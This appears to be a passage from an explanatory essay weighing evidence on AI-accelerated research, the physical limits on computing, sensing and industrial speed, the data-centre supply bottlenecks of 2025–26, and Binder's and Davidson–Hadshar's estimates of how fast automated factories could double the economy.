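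*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a more balanced conclusion by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. If only capability improved, the same chips would be spread over more tasks, leaving less computing for each. Both therefore have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means a return above 1 for each.

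In the paper, Karthik Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and estimates of how fast it improves vary about tenfold between sources.

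The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, and such a shortage would make an acceleration less likely. The capability estimate may also be too high. It relies on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. That length has recently doubled every 131 days. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Inside OpenAI, the length of real research task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart. Even so, with the other inputs at their central values, Tadepalli's capability condition would fail only if the doubling time were longer than about 15 months.

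### Is AI research already faster?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of what its models can do had risen steadily. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

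A month later, OpenAI published figures that suggested a sharp acceleration. They gave the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. Roughly, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had 2.7 equally likely options, and the newer model as if it had 2.1.

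These findings are compatible because they come from different companies and measure different things. DeepMind's index measures what finished models can do, whereas loss measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training. Models then go through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code but doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different capability scores, 127 and 149.

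The sevenfold figure is also less dramatic than it looks, because OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, so the recent fall looks fast partly because the earlier one was so slow. The post also mentions possible measurement problems, including a change in how the models divide text into pieces and the small amount of text in the test.

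Neither measure isolates the effect of AI on research. A company can lower its loss by buying more chips, and OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. OpenAI also says that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, made a stronger claim at the end of November. He said that AI's help in building its successors had driven the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's October report unless a good deal changed in a few weeks, and the article gives no figures.

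The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. It found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check that finding.

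Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. A short paper in METR's *Notes* argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. That would be a large gain, but much smaller than the increase in code. Besides writing code, researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for the results.

More AI reasoning also doesn't guarantee good ideas. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 of working time for each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave AI agents up to $10,000 per attempt, which would fund about a 4% improvement by people at that rate. The two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% respectively, as The Decoder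 reported in *METR introduces a new metric*. The agents started from a program that people had already improved many times, so the easy gains were gone. Newer models would probably do better.

Some of the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method can speed up progress for a few years without making the next one easier to find.

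### From AI research to other research

Faster AI research could leave most other research almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow abilities, so AI could become superhuman at improving its own code while remaining mediocre at running a chemistry laboratory. They think progress could still spill over to broader abilities, for example if a narrow system discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

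Suppose that half of all research effort, measured by its cost, is work that computers can do and check, and that this half becomes unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves is 0.5, total research effort doubles. With the American return to research of 0.32, income would eventually be 25% higher than otherwise, and growth would then return to 1.7%. If σ is 0.8, research effort would rise sixteenfold and income would end up about 2.4 times as high, but growth would still return to 1.7%. Growth would stay higher only if the half that relies on laboratories, prototypes and field trials kept getting faster.

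## Which physical delays remain when computing is fast?

Faster computers could speed up laboratory work and field trials when people are waiting for a calculation, but may not help at all when they are waiting for a signal from another continent or a crop in a field. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* compares the speed limits of these processes and concludes that computing is still very far from its limit, whereas communication has almost reached its own.

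### Processing and communication

A computer calculates by changing the physical state of matter, so it can't run faster than that state can change. For ordinary materials the limit is about 10^15 changes a second. Beyond that, each change takes more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, so the material starts to break up. Today's processors run at a few billion cycles a second, which Sandberg puts at about 100,000 times below the limit. A one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but its matter would be in a state similar to that of the Big Bang.

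Sandberg also fitted S-shaped curves to past improvements in computing power, to see where progress might level off. The median curve allows about 20 more orders of magnitude, and 95% of the curves allow at least another factor of 100,000. The median is a weak estimate, because the early part of an S-curve looks the same wherever it later flattens. But both methods suggest that computing can still improve a great deal.

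Network latency has limited room to fall because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed but need a clear line of sight. London and New York are about 5,600 km apart, so light needs at least 37 milliseconds to go there and back. A real message takes around 70 milliseconds, so perfect engineering could cut the delay by about half, after which no further reduction would be possible. Bandwidth can still grow enormously, but users' internet connections have been gaining about 50% in capacity each year, and at that pace they would reach the physical limits before 2100.

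To a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, the 70-millisecond round trip across the Atlantic would feel like 70 seconds, so a conversation would be about as slow as texting. Talking across a city would be much easier, because a signal can travel 30 km through fibre and back in 0.3 milliseconds, which would feel like 0.3 seconds.

The speed of light also limits the size of fast machines. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so in a computer with a one-nanosecond cycle, parts further apart than that can't affect each other within one cycle. At 10^15 cycles a second, the distance shrinks to 300 nanometres, less than the length of most bacteria. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a cycle ten times as short leaves a thousandth of the space for parts that have to work in step.

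Engineers can still build a large computer out of small, fast parts, but the parts must do most of their work independently. Sandberg compares this to an empire, which can't hold a distant province if rebels have time to raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. Emperors therefore gave local governors the power to act. Very fast computers in different cities would similarly have to make many decisions without consulting each other.

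### Sensing and moving

A fast computer is also limited by how quickly it can get information about the world. Suppose a light sensor receives a million photons a second. If it takes 100 readings a second, each one catches about 10,000 photons, and the count varies by about 1% because photons arrive at random. If it takes a million readings a second, each one catches one photon on average, and more than a third catch none. A brighter lamp or a bigger lens can remove this noise but faster processing can't, which is why Sandberg expects fast computation to work best where signals are strong.

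Moving things is slower still. When a processor sends a command to a machine part, such as a robot arm, the number of processor cycles that pass before it gets a response is roughly

cycles = (2/v + K) × L × f

where L is the length of the part, v is the speed of the signal, K is the part's sluggishness (its response time per metre of length), and f is the number of processor cycles per second. (Sandberg's paper divides by f, which must be a slip, since a faster processor gets through more cycles during the same wait.) Suppose that an arm one metre long takes a tenth of a second to respond, and the processor runs at three billion cycles a second. The signals account for about 30 cycles and the arm for 300 million. With a processor ten times as fast, the arm would arrive at practically the same moment.

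A smaller arm would help more. In this formula response time is proportional to length, so an arm a tenth as long responds ten times as fast. Some factory work could speed up the same way. A machine tool scaled down to a fifth of its length weighs 1/125 as much. If it makes parts that are also 1/125 as heavy, but five times as often, it produces five times as much per kilogram of machinery. This is useful for making small things, but a crane that lifts bridge sections has to be large, and some processes, such as those that use ovens, don't follow this scaling.

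### When speed is worth having

Sandberg points out that speed can add value by making one event happen before another, as well as by increasing output per hour. A diagnosis is more useful before a disease becomes untreatable. A weather forecast can save a harvest if it takes a few hours to calculate, but is useless if it takes years. Sandberg also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a discovery is worth only what people gain by having the answer sooner than they otherwise would. On this view, finding a cure three years early is worth three years of cured patients, not the whole future value of the cure.

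Many of these gains largely end once computation is fast enough for the task. An airbag's control unit must decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and since then faster chips have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km a second, so they take nearly half a minute to reach a train 100 km away. If the calculation takes one second, making it instantaneous would add only one second of warning.

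Control systems behave similarly. A helmsman who reacts too late oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. Quicker reactions steady the boat, but reacting faster still adds little. Further increases in speed may cross other thresholds, and crossing one can matter a great deal. According to Sandberg, computing became fast enough in 2006 for cars to drive themselves in natural surroundings. Twenty years later people still do most of the driving, so fast computing was evidently not the only requirement.

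### Concrete, chips, crops and bodies

The table gives typical durations for some waits that depend on chemistry or biology, and how long each would feel to a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours.

| Process | Duration | At 1,000 times human speed | Can better design avoid the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching its standard strength | 28 days | 77 years | Mostly |
| Making an advanced chip | About 90 days | 246 years | Partly |
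| Growing cells for a biological drug | 30 to 60 days | 82 to 164 years | Partly |
| Growing spring wheat | About 4 months | About 330 years | Partly, at a high cost |
| Human pregnancy | 9 months | 750 years | No |

Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water, and engineers conventionally test its strength after 28 days. Builders rarely wait that long, because ordinary concrete has roughly two thirds of its final strength after a week, often enough to continue with the next floor. Factories that cast concrete parts can heat them and take them out of the mould within a day. A designer who needs to build faster could use a steel frame.

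Chips take longer because manufacturers build them in layers and must finish each layer before starting the next. Part of the 90 days is spent waiting for a free machine, so factories can finish urgent wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) much sooner by giving them priority. With better scheduling, the process might take about a month. The delay affects research more than the supply of existing chips, because a full production line delivers chips every day. If designers need one finished chip before they can design the next, they can complete only about four rounds a year, although good simulations reduce the number of rounds they need.

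Farmers can grow more wheat by planting more fields, but this doesn't make the wheat grow faster. Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of wheat a year by giving it 22 hours of light a day, which greatly speeds up the development of new varieties. Growing a country's food this way would take far too much electricity. Breeding can also make the organism itself grow faster. Chickens now reach market weight in under seven weeks, compared with about sixteen in the 1920s, but this took many generations of breeding.

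Medical researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring an early sign of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. Trials of HIV drugs became much shorter once doctors could measure the virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see who fell ill. But researchers first have to show that the early measurement predicts the outcome that matters, and for a disease that develops slowly, that takes at least one long study. This makes it especially hard to test a treatment meant to keep people healthy at 90.

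Sandberg notes that the time needed to find a fault in a machine is proportional to the average time between failures, and that more testers can shorten it. If a fault appears once in a million hours of driving, a thousand cars will reveal it after about a thousand hours each. But adding testers works only for faults that occur at random. If a seal perishes after twenty years, testing a thousand new seals for a week reveals very little, so engineers have to use heat or pressure to imitate ageing.

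### The AI build-out of 2025 and 2026

The companies that build AI have also run into physical delays. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, uses satellites to track 93 data centres built specifically for AI. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years and reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). At that rate, capacity doubled about every seven months.

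The IEA expects much slower growth for data centres as a whole. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so the projection implies that their use will grow by almost 16% a year and double in a little under five years. World electricity demand grew by only 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and would take more than 20 years to double at that rate. AI sites grew so fast partly because they started from almost nothing. But the IEA also says that shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment lowered its projection.

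Growth in electricity use understates the growth of computing. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, so each terawatt-hour now powers far more computing. Companies have used much of this gain for more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

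Some physical delays are mostly queues, such as the wait for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average American waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid, as National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* reports. Making a large transformer takes only about three months, so roughly nine tenths of a 128-week wait is time in the queue. Before the shortage, customers waited 6 to 12 months in all, according to the Italian magazine Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* still put the wait for a large transformer at more than three years in some cases.

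Such a queue can take years to clear even after a factory doubles its output. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 250 orders waiting, so a new customer waits two and a half years. If new orders come in at 130 a year, the queue grows. If the factory then doubles its output to 200, the queue shrinks by only 70 a year and takes more than three and a half years to clear. Orders in Europe may also surge. Grid operators there plan to add 2,820 power transformers by 2035, with demand rising sharply between 2028 and 2032, according to Chen's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*.

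A new transformer factory also needs the special steel used in transformer cores. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) reports that the mills that make this steel are already at capacity, and according to the National Law Review article, only one company produces it in the United States. Investment that removes one delay can therefore lengthen another further up the supply chain.

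The same thing has happened with chips. In 2025 there was a major shortage of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit. By early 2026 the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, had become acute. Making this memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. Manufacturers are building more factories, but each takes about two years to bring into operation, far longer than it takes to make a chip. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

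Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Panorama gives two to three years for the building and about twice that for a high-voltage line or substation. The IEA estimates that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, though some of that time is spent on permits rather than construction. Connection queues also exaggerate the shortage. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, almost three times the state grid's record demand, but many of those projects will never be built. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned by 2030, which is a serious problem but would leave most of that capacity on schedule.

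Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating their own power from gas. They have proposed about 70 gigawatts of generation at data centres, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on an IEA report from 2026. The same commentary puts the wait for gas turbines at five years. Some companies use jet engines instead, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that these are also scarce, with turbine blades in especially short supply.

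On-site power also has the technical problem Sandberg describes, in which a fast computer is attached to a slow machine. AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, which gas plants cannot easily match. Developers therefore need batteries to cover the swings. The IEA calculates that they also need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

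Where transmission lines are scarce, the simplest solution is often to build data centres near spare power and send the results over long cables, since bandwidth is cheap. Many data centres can tolerate the added delay, because a person who asks an AI system a question will hardly notice an extra 50 milliseconds, and no user is waiting while a model trains.

The IEA thinks investment in energy equipment and chip factories could allow faster growth after 2030. Customers used to get electrical transformers within a year, and nothing about the physics has changed, which supports this view. But even with very fast AI designers, the queues wouldn't get shorter until the new factories were running.

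## How quickly could automated factories double the economy?

A new transformer factory needs steel, concrete and machine tools, all of which come from other factories. If machines did all the work, a shortage of people would no longer limit the number of factories, and the economy could grow as fast as existing factories could build new ones. Published government statistics are enough to estimate that speed roughly.

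### The von Neumann growth rate

Imagine an island that makes only one thing, a general-purpose machine that builds more machines. Each machine is worth $100 and turns out $100 worth of machines and parts a year. Production uses up $50 of that, and another $10 replaces machines that wear out. The remaining $40 is new machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years. In symbols,

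g = (1 − a − d) / b

where a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out capital, and b is the value of the capital that yields a dollar of output a year.

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, as this island does. If the islanders sold half the new machines abroad to buy food, growth would halve and the doubling time would rise to 3.5 years.

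When an economy makes many products, their proportions matter. An island with plenty of steel but few machine tools can't use more steel until it has more tools. For a whole economy the equation becomes

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

The list x gives every industry's output, and the tables A, D and B show how much each industry needs from every other for materials, replacements and new capital, respectively. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible growth rate, g, and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

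### Binder's estimate from American data

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, solved this equation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used 2017 data on 398 industries and assumed that machines could do every job, but that each industry otherwise kept its 2017 methods.

With free labour and today's factory hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. The real economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless today because nobody would be available to staff them.

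Binder then made the calculation more realistic one step at a time:

| Growth per year (continuous rate) | Today's hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to enter service | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
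| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time after all the steps | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

"Wartime hours" means running plants day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder expects automated factories' hours to fall between these and the last column, which gives a final doubling time of roughly one to two years. At today's operating hours, growth would be about 26% a year, just short of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

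Consumption accounts for the largest reduction, but the estimate for it has the weakest evidence. Binder took that estimate from a standard model of how much a patient society would save, and nobody has observed how people save when capital can double in a year.

The free-labour result does not depend much on using American data. Cruder data for 16 rich countries give growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of 1.8 and 1.0 years. The method also has a respectable record. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected in 1945 American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy changed only moderately over those five years, whereas one that had doubled several times would differ much more from the economy the data describe.

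### Why cheaper computing adds little after automation

To price machine labour, Binder assumed that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130 workers. That number depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of this span a factor of 10,000.

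Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so $30,000 is a guess about mass production. The guess has some basis, since the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and robots use much the same parts as cars. Binder also argues that control is the main thing robots lack. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work under competent control.

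Reducing these robot and compute costs to zero makes labour free, but raises growth only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year and shortens the doubling time by about five weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output and robot factories for 1.4%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Once machines do all the work, growth depends mostly on how quickly the economy can produce buildings and heavy equipment.

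Cheaper compute does matter if machine labour starts out expensive. Binder also calculated growth with robots and compute at ten times the central cost. His three results fit a simple pattern, in which each additional multiple of the central cost adds about 0.15 years to 1/g. Extending the pattern gives a rough figure for a hundredfold cost:

| Cost of robots and compute | Growth per year | Doubling time |
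|---|---|---|
| 100 times the central estimate (extrapolated) | 0.06 | 11 years |
| 10 times | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Central estimate | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Free | 0.61 | 1.1 years |

The first tenfold fall in cost would shorten the doubling time by about nine years, and the second by less than one year. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth, but a fall from 0.56 to 0.33 is significant.

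Trammell and Korinek conclude from growth theory that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, because machines could then build copies of themselves. They also conclude that automating research would speed up this rise, but might not be enough to cause it without automated production.

### Waiting for new capital

A factory produces nothing until it is finished. The lag between committing resources to capital and getting output from it matters much more in a fast-growing economy. If the economy grows 2% a year, a two-year lag makes capital about 4% more expensive, because the resources could have been growing elsewhere. At 60% a year, the same lag makes capital 3.3 times as expensive.

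A one-sector economy shows how this limits growth. Suppose that each dollar of capital produces k dollars of new capital a year, and that the new capital enters service τ years later. The capital arriving today then depends on how much existed τ years ago:

yearly increase in K at time t = k × K(t − τ)

If K grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gτ) at that earlier date. The yearly increase is also g × K(t), so dividing both sides by K(t) gives

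g = k × exp(−gτ)

Growth appears on both sides because faster growth makes the wait more costly. Solving the equation numerically gives these doubling times:

| New capital per dollar of capital per year (k) | No lag | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 5.9 months | 7.3 months |
| 20 | 13 days | 7 weeks | 2.4 months |
| 200 | 1.3 days | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

With a lag of six months, making factories ten times as productive by raising k from 2 to 20 makes the economy grow only about three times as fast, with growth rising from 1.13 to 3.5 a year. Doubling k to 40 would then raise growth by about a quarter, whereas halving the lag to three months instead would raise it by half.

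Very fast computing could improve both k and τ through better factory designs and construction planning. But it can't shorten the part of the lag that comes from hardening concrete or processing silicon wafers. If new capital took six months to enter service, the formula implies that Hanson's monthly doubling would require factories to produce their own value about every 16 hours, because the economy would double six times during the wait. With a lag of two weeks, they would have to produce it only about 11 times a year.

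Binder's lags reduce growth less than this because his economy doubles more slowly. At wartime hours, a one-year lag for buildings and none for equipment lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials shortly before the factory opens.

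These figures leave out the long waits for equipment such as transformers. That is reasonable for an economy already growing steadily in the right proportions, because transformer makers would have expanded along with other industries, but less so for the years it would take to reach that state.

### Ore, oil and sunlight

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. Copper is the most important case among bulk industrial metals. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, and halving the grade doubles the rock that must be dug and crushed per tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment as today after that doubling, and 3.3 times as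 much if the economy were ten times its present size.

Metals reduce growth in the model by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy, iron ore is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses if people accept larger motors and thicker cables. The estimate becomes unreliable beyond about a tenfold expansion. Below a grade of roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

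Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Doubling the capital stock with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold expansion would take at least 2,500 billion. Gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the energy, growth at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, using costs projected for 2030. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table of steps, which allows only for doubled mining costs, so the table probably understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would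 not be enough for a reliable supply and that batteries could be expensive.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier analysis from Forethought, raised a more basic limit. A solar panel takes between one and four years to collect as much energy as its manufacture used, so the reader argued that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. The minimum is shorter, because the first new panels start working before the last ones are ready. If all their energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could double in 0.693 times the payback period, or between 8 months and 2.8 years. It would double more slowly in a real economy, which also needs energy for other things. Thinner panels could shorten the payback period, as long as they were strong enough to survive storms.

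### Starting from today's economy

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy produces plenty of consumer goods and services, but machinery is only 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. The share of metals would need to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Binder therefore modelled the transition, using a simpler version of the tables with 71 industries. In the model, a planner chooses where to invest but must keep consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start from so little. Energy is slower, since it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. With realistic lags and saving, its output first doubles after about four to five years, then doubles again in about two more.

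Cutting consumption further helps little once people save more than about 70% of output, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because most of them are houses or are still in use.

The amount invested at the start also has surprisingly little effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investors use part of GDP to start a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Because the sector grows exponentially, starting with less than a hundredth of the money means it needs only a few more doublings to reach the same size.

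These modelled economies are planned, and Binder expects a real boom to be messier. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and hire construction workers away from other projects, so physical goods might become more expensive at first. Factories might also employ more people for a while. The model starts with robots and AI that can do every job, which leaves out the years companies might spend learning to use them.

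### Better recipes, including old ones

Manufacturers chose today's methods for a world where labour is expensive and capital takes decades to double. Automated factories wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy will be vastly larger long before then.

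Some of the best production methods for automated factories might be old ones. Binder calculates that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because progress in manufacturing mostly consisted of replacing workers with machines. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people per tonne of steel than a modern mill does, but needed less equipment. If robots did those people's jobs for about 8% of their wages, the old mill would be the better choice.

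In Binder's model, the economy could double in four to eight months if each industry can choose any production method, current or past. The slower end of this range is better supported. The doubling time is just over seven months, with a growth rate of 1.12 a year, when the model removes what only human workers need and uses the best method from any period for goods that have barely changed, such as electricity and aluminium.

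The fastest estimates also rely on building equipment more cheaply. Binder asked Claude how much cheaper each type of equipment could get, and says no empirical data support its answers. All of these rates again assume that people reinvest everything, and Binder didn't recalculate the cost of ore and fuel for the new methods. If people consumed about half of the output, the range of doubling times would be closer to 8 to 16 months.

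Binder has promised a fourth instalment on how fast production could grow with much better technology, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder's series holds technology fixed or goes back to older methods. A year earlier, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketched what might happen if technology kept improving. In what they describe as a rough research note, they expect growth to speed up in three stages.

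In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch through a phone camera and tell an inexperienced electrician what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives about a tenfold increase in physical output, which they think could happen within a few years.

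This is the least convincing part of their argument. The factor of three comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, but some of that difference reflects better locations, higher prices or errors in the data. Binder treats only about a third of the measured spread between factories as removable by AI. Production also requires materials, and even perfectly directed workers can't build ten times as many cars without a lot more steel.

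In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and start to build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly it could double once robots build themselves:

- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). At that pace, capital would take about two years to produce its own value. Round-the-clock operation and better management might cut this to a year or less.
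- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But the purchase price assumes that the robot's maker can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. If the number of factories had to double every year, robots would have to cover that cost much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar therefore arrive at one to two years, or about a year if cheap AI also replaces the engineers and managers.

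The first method gives about the same answer as Binder's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach, and both calculations compare the output of today's factories with the capital they use. The version of the note with readers' comments also gives a more cautious real-world estimate, that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

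After that, they expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. In other industries, production has typically had to double one to five times before costs halved, and halving the cost of a robot would double the growth rate. If halving the cost takes three doublings, and the first doubling lasts a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. Like the series for Yudkowsky's self-improving chip engineers, this infinite series has a finite sum, in this case six years.

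Lags would interrupt the series much earlier. Halving the cost of robots doubles k in the lag formula, but with a six-month lag, raising k from 2 to 4 increases the growth rate by only half. The growth rate would keep doubling only if construction and delivery times fell along with costs. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that the factories and infrastructure robots need might improve more slowly than the robots themselves.

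The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of such machines might double in days or weeks.

### Could chips, mines or a lack of customers hold it back?

One reader of Binder's series doubted that the most advanced chip factories could double output every year, because they are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that, of the feedback loops that could improve AI, chip production probably has the longest lag.

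djbinder, as Binder calls himself on the forum, replied that chips are such a small part of the necessary capital that an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories in advance. That would be expensive but not impossible. If the economy grew at 0.6 a year and a chip factory took three years to build, the investment would have to earn about six times its original cost to keep up with the rest of the economy. With data centres at only half a per cent of output, the economy could probably bear this.

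The reply is much weaker for the transition. Companies already face shortages of memory chips, and they would have had to start more factories three years ago to prevent them. Binder admits that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that his data could hide the problem inside a broader industry. The bottleneck would be worse if AI workers needed far more compute than human brains seem to. Binder says a thousandfold difference could strongly slow growth, but he expects AI to become more efficient before long.

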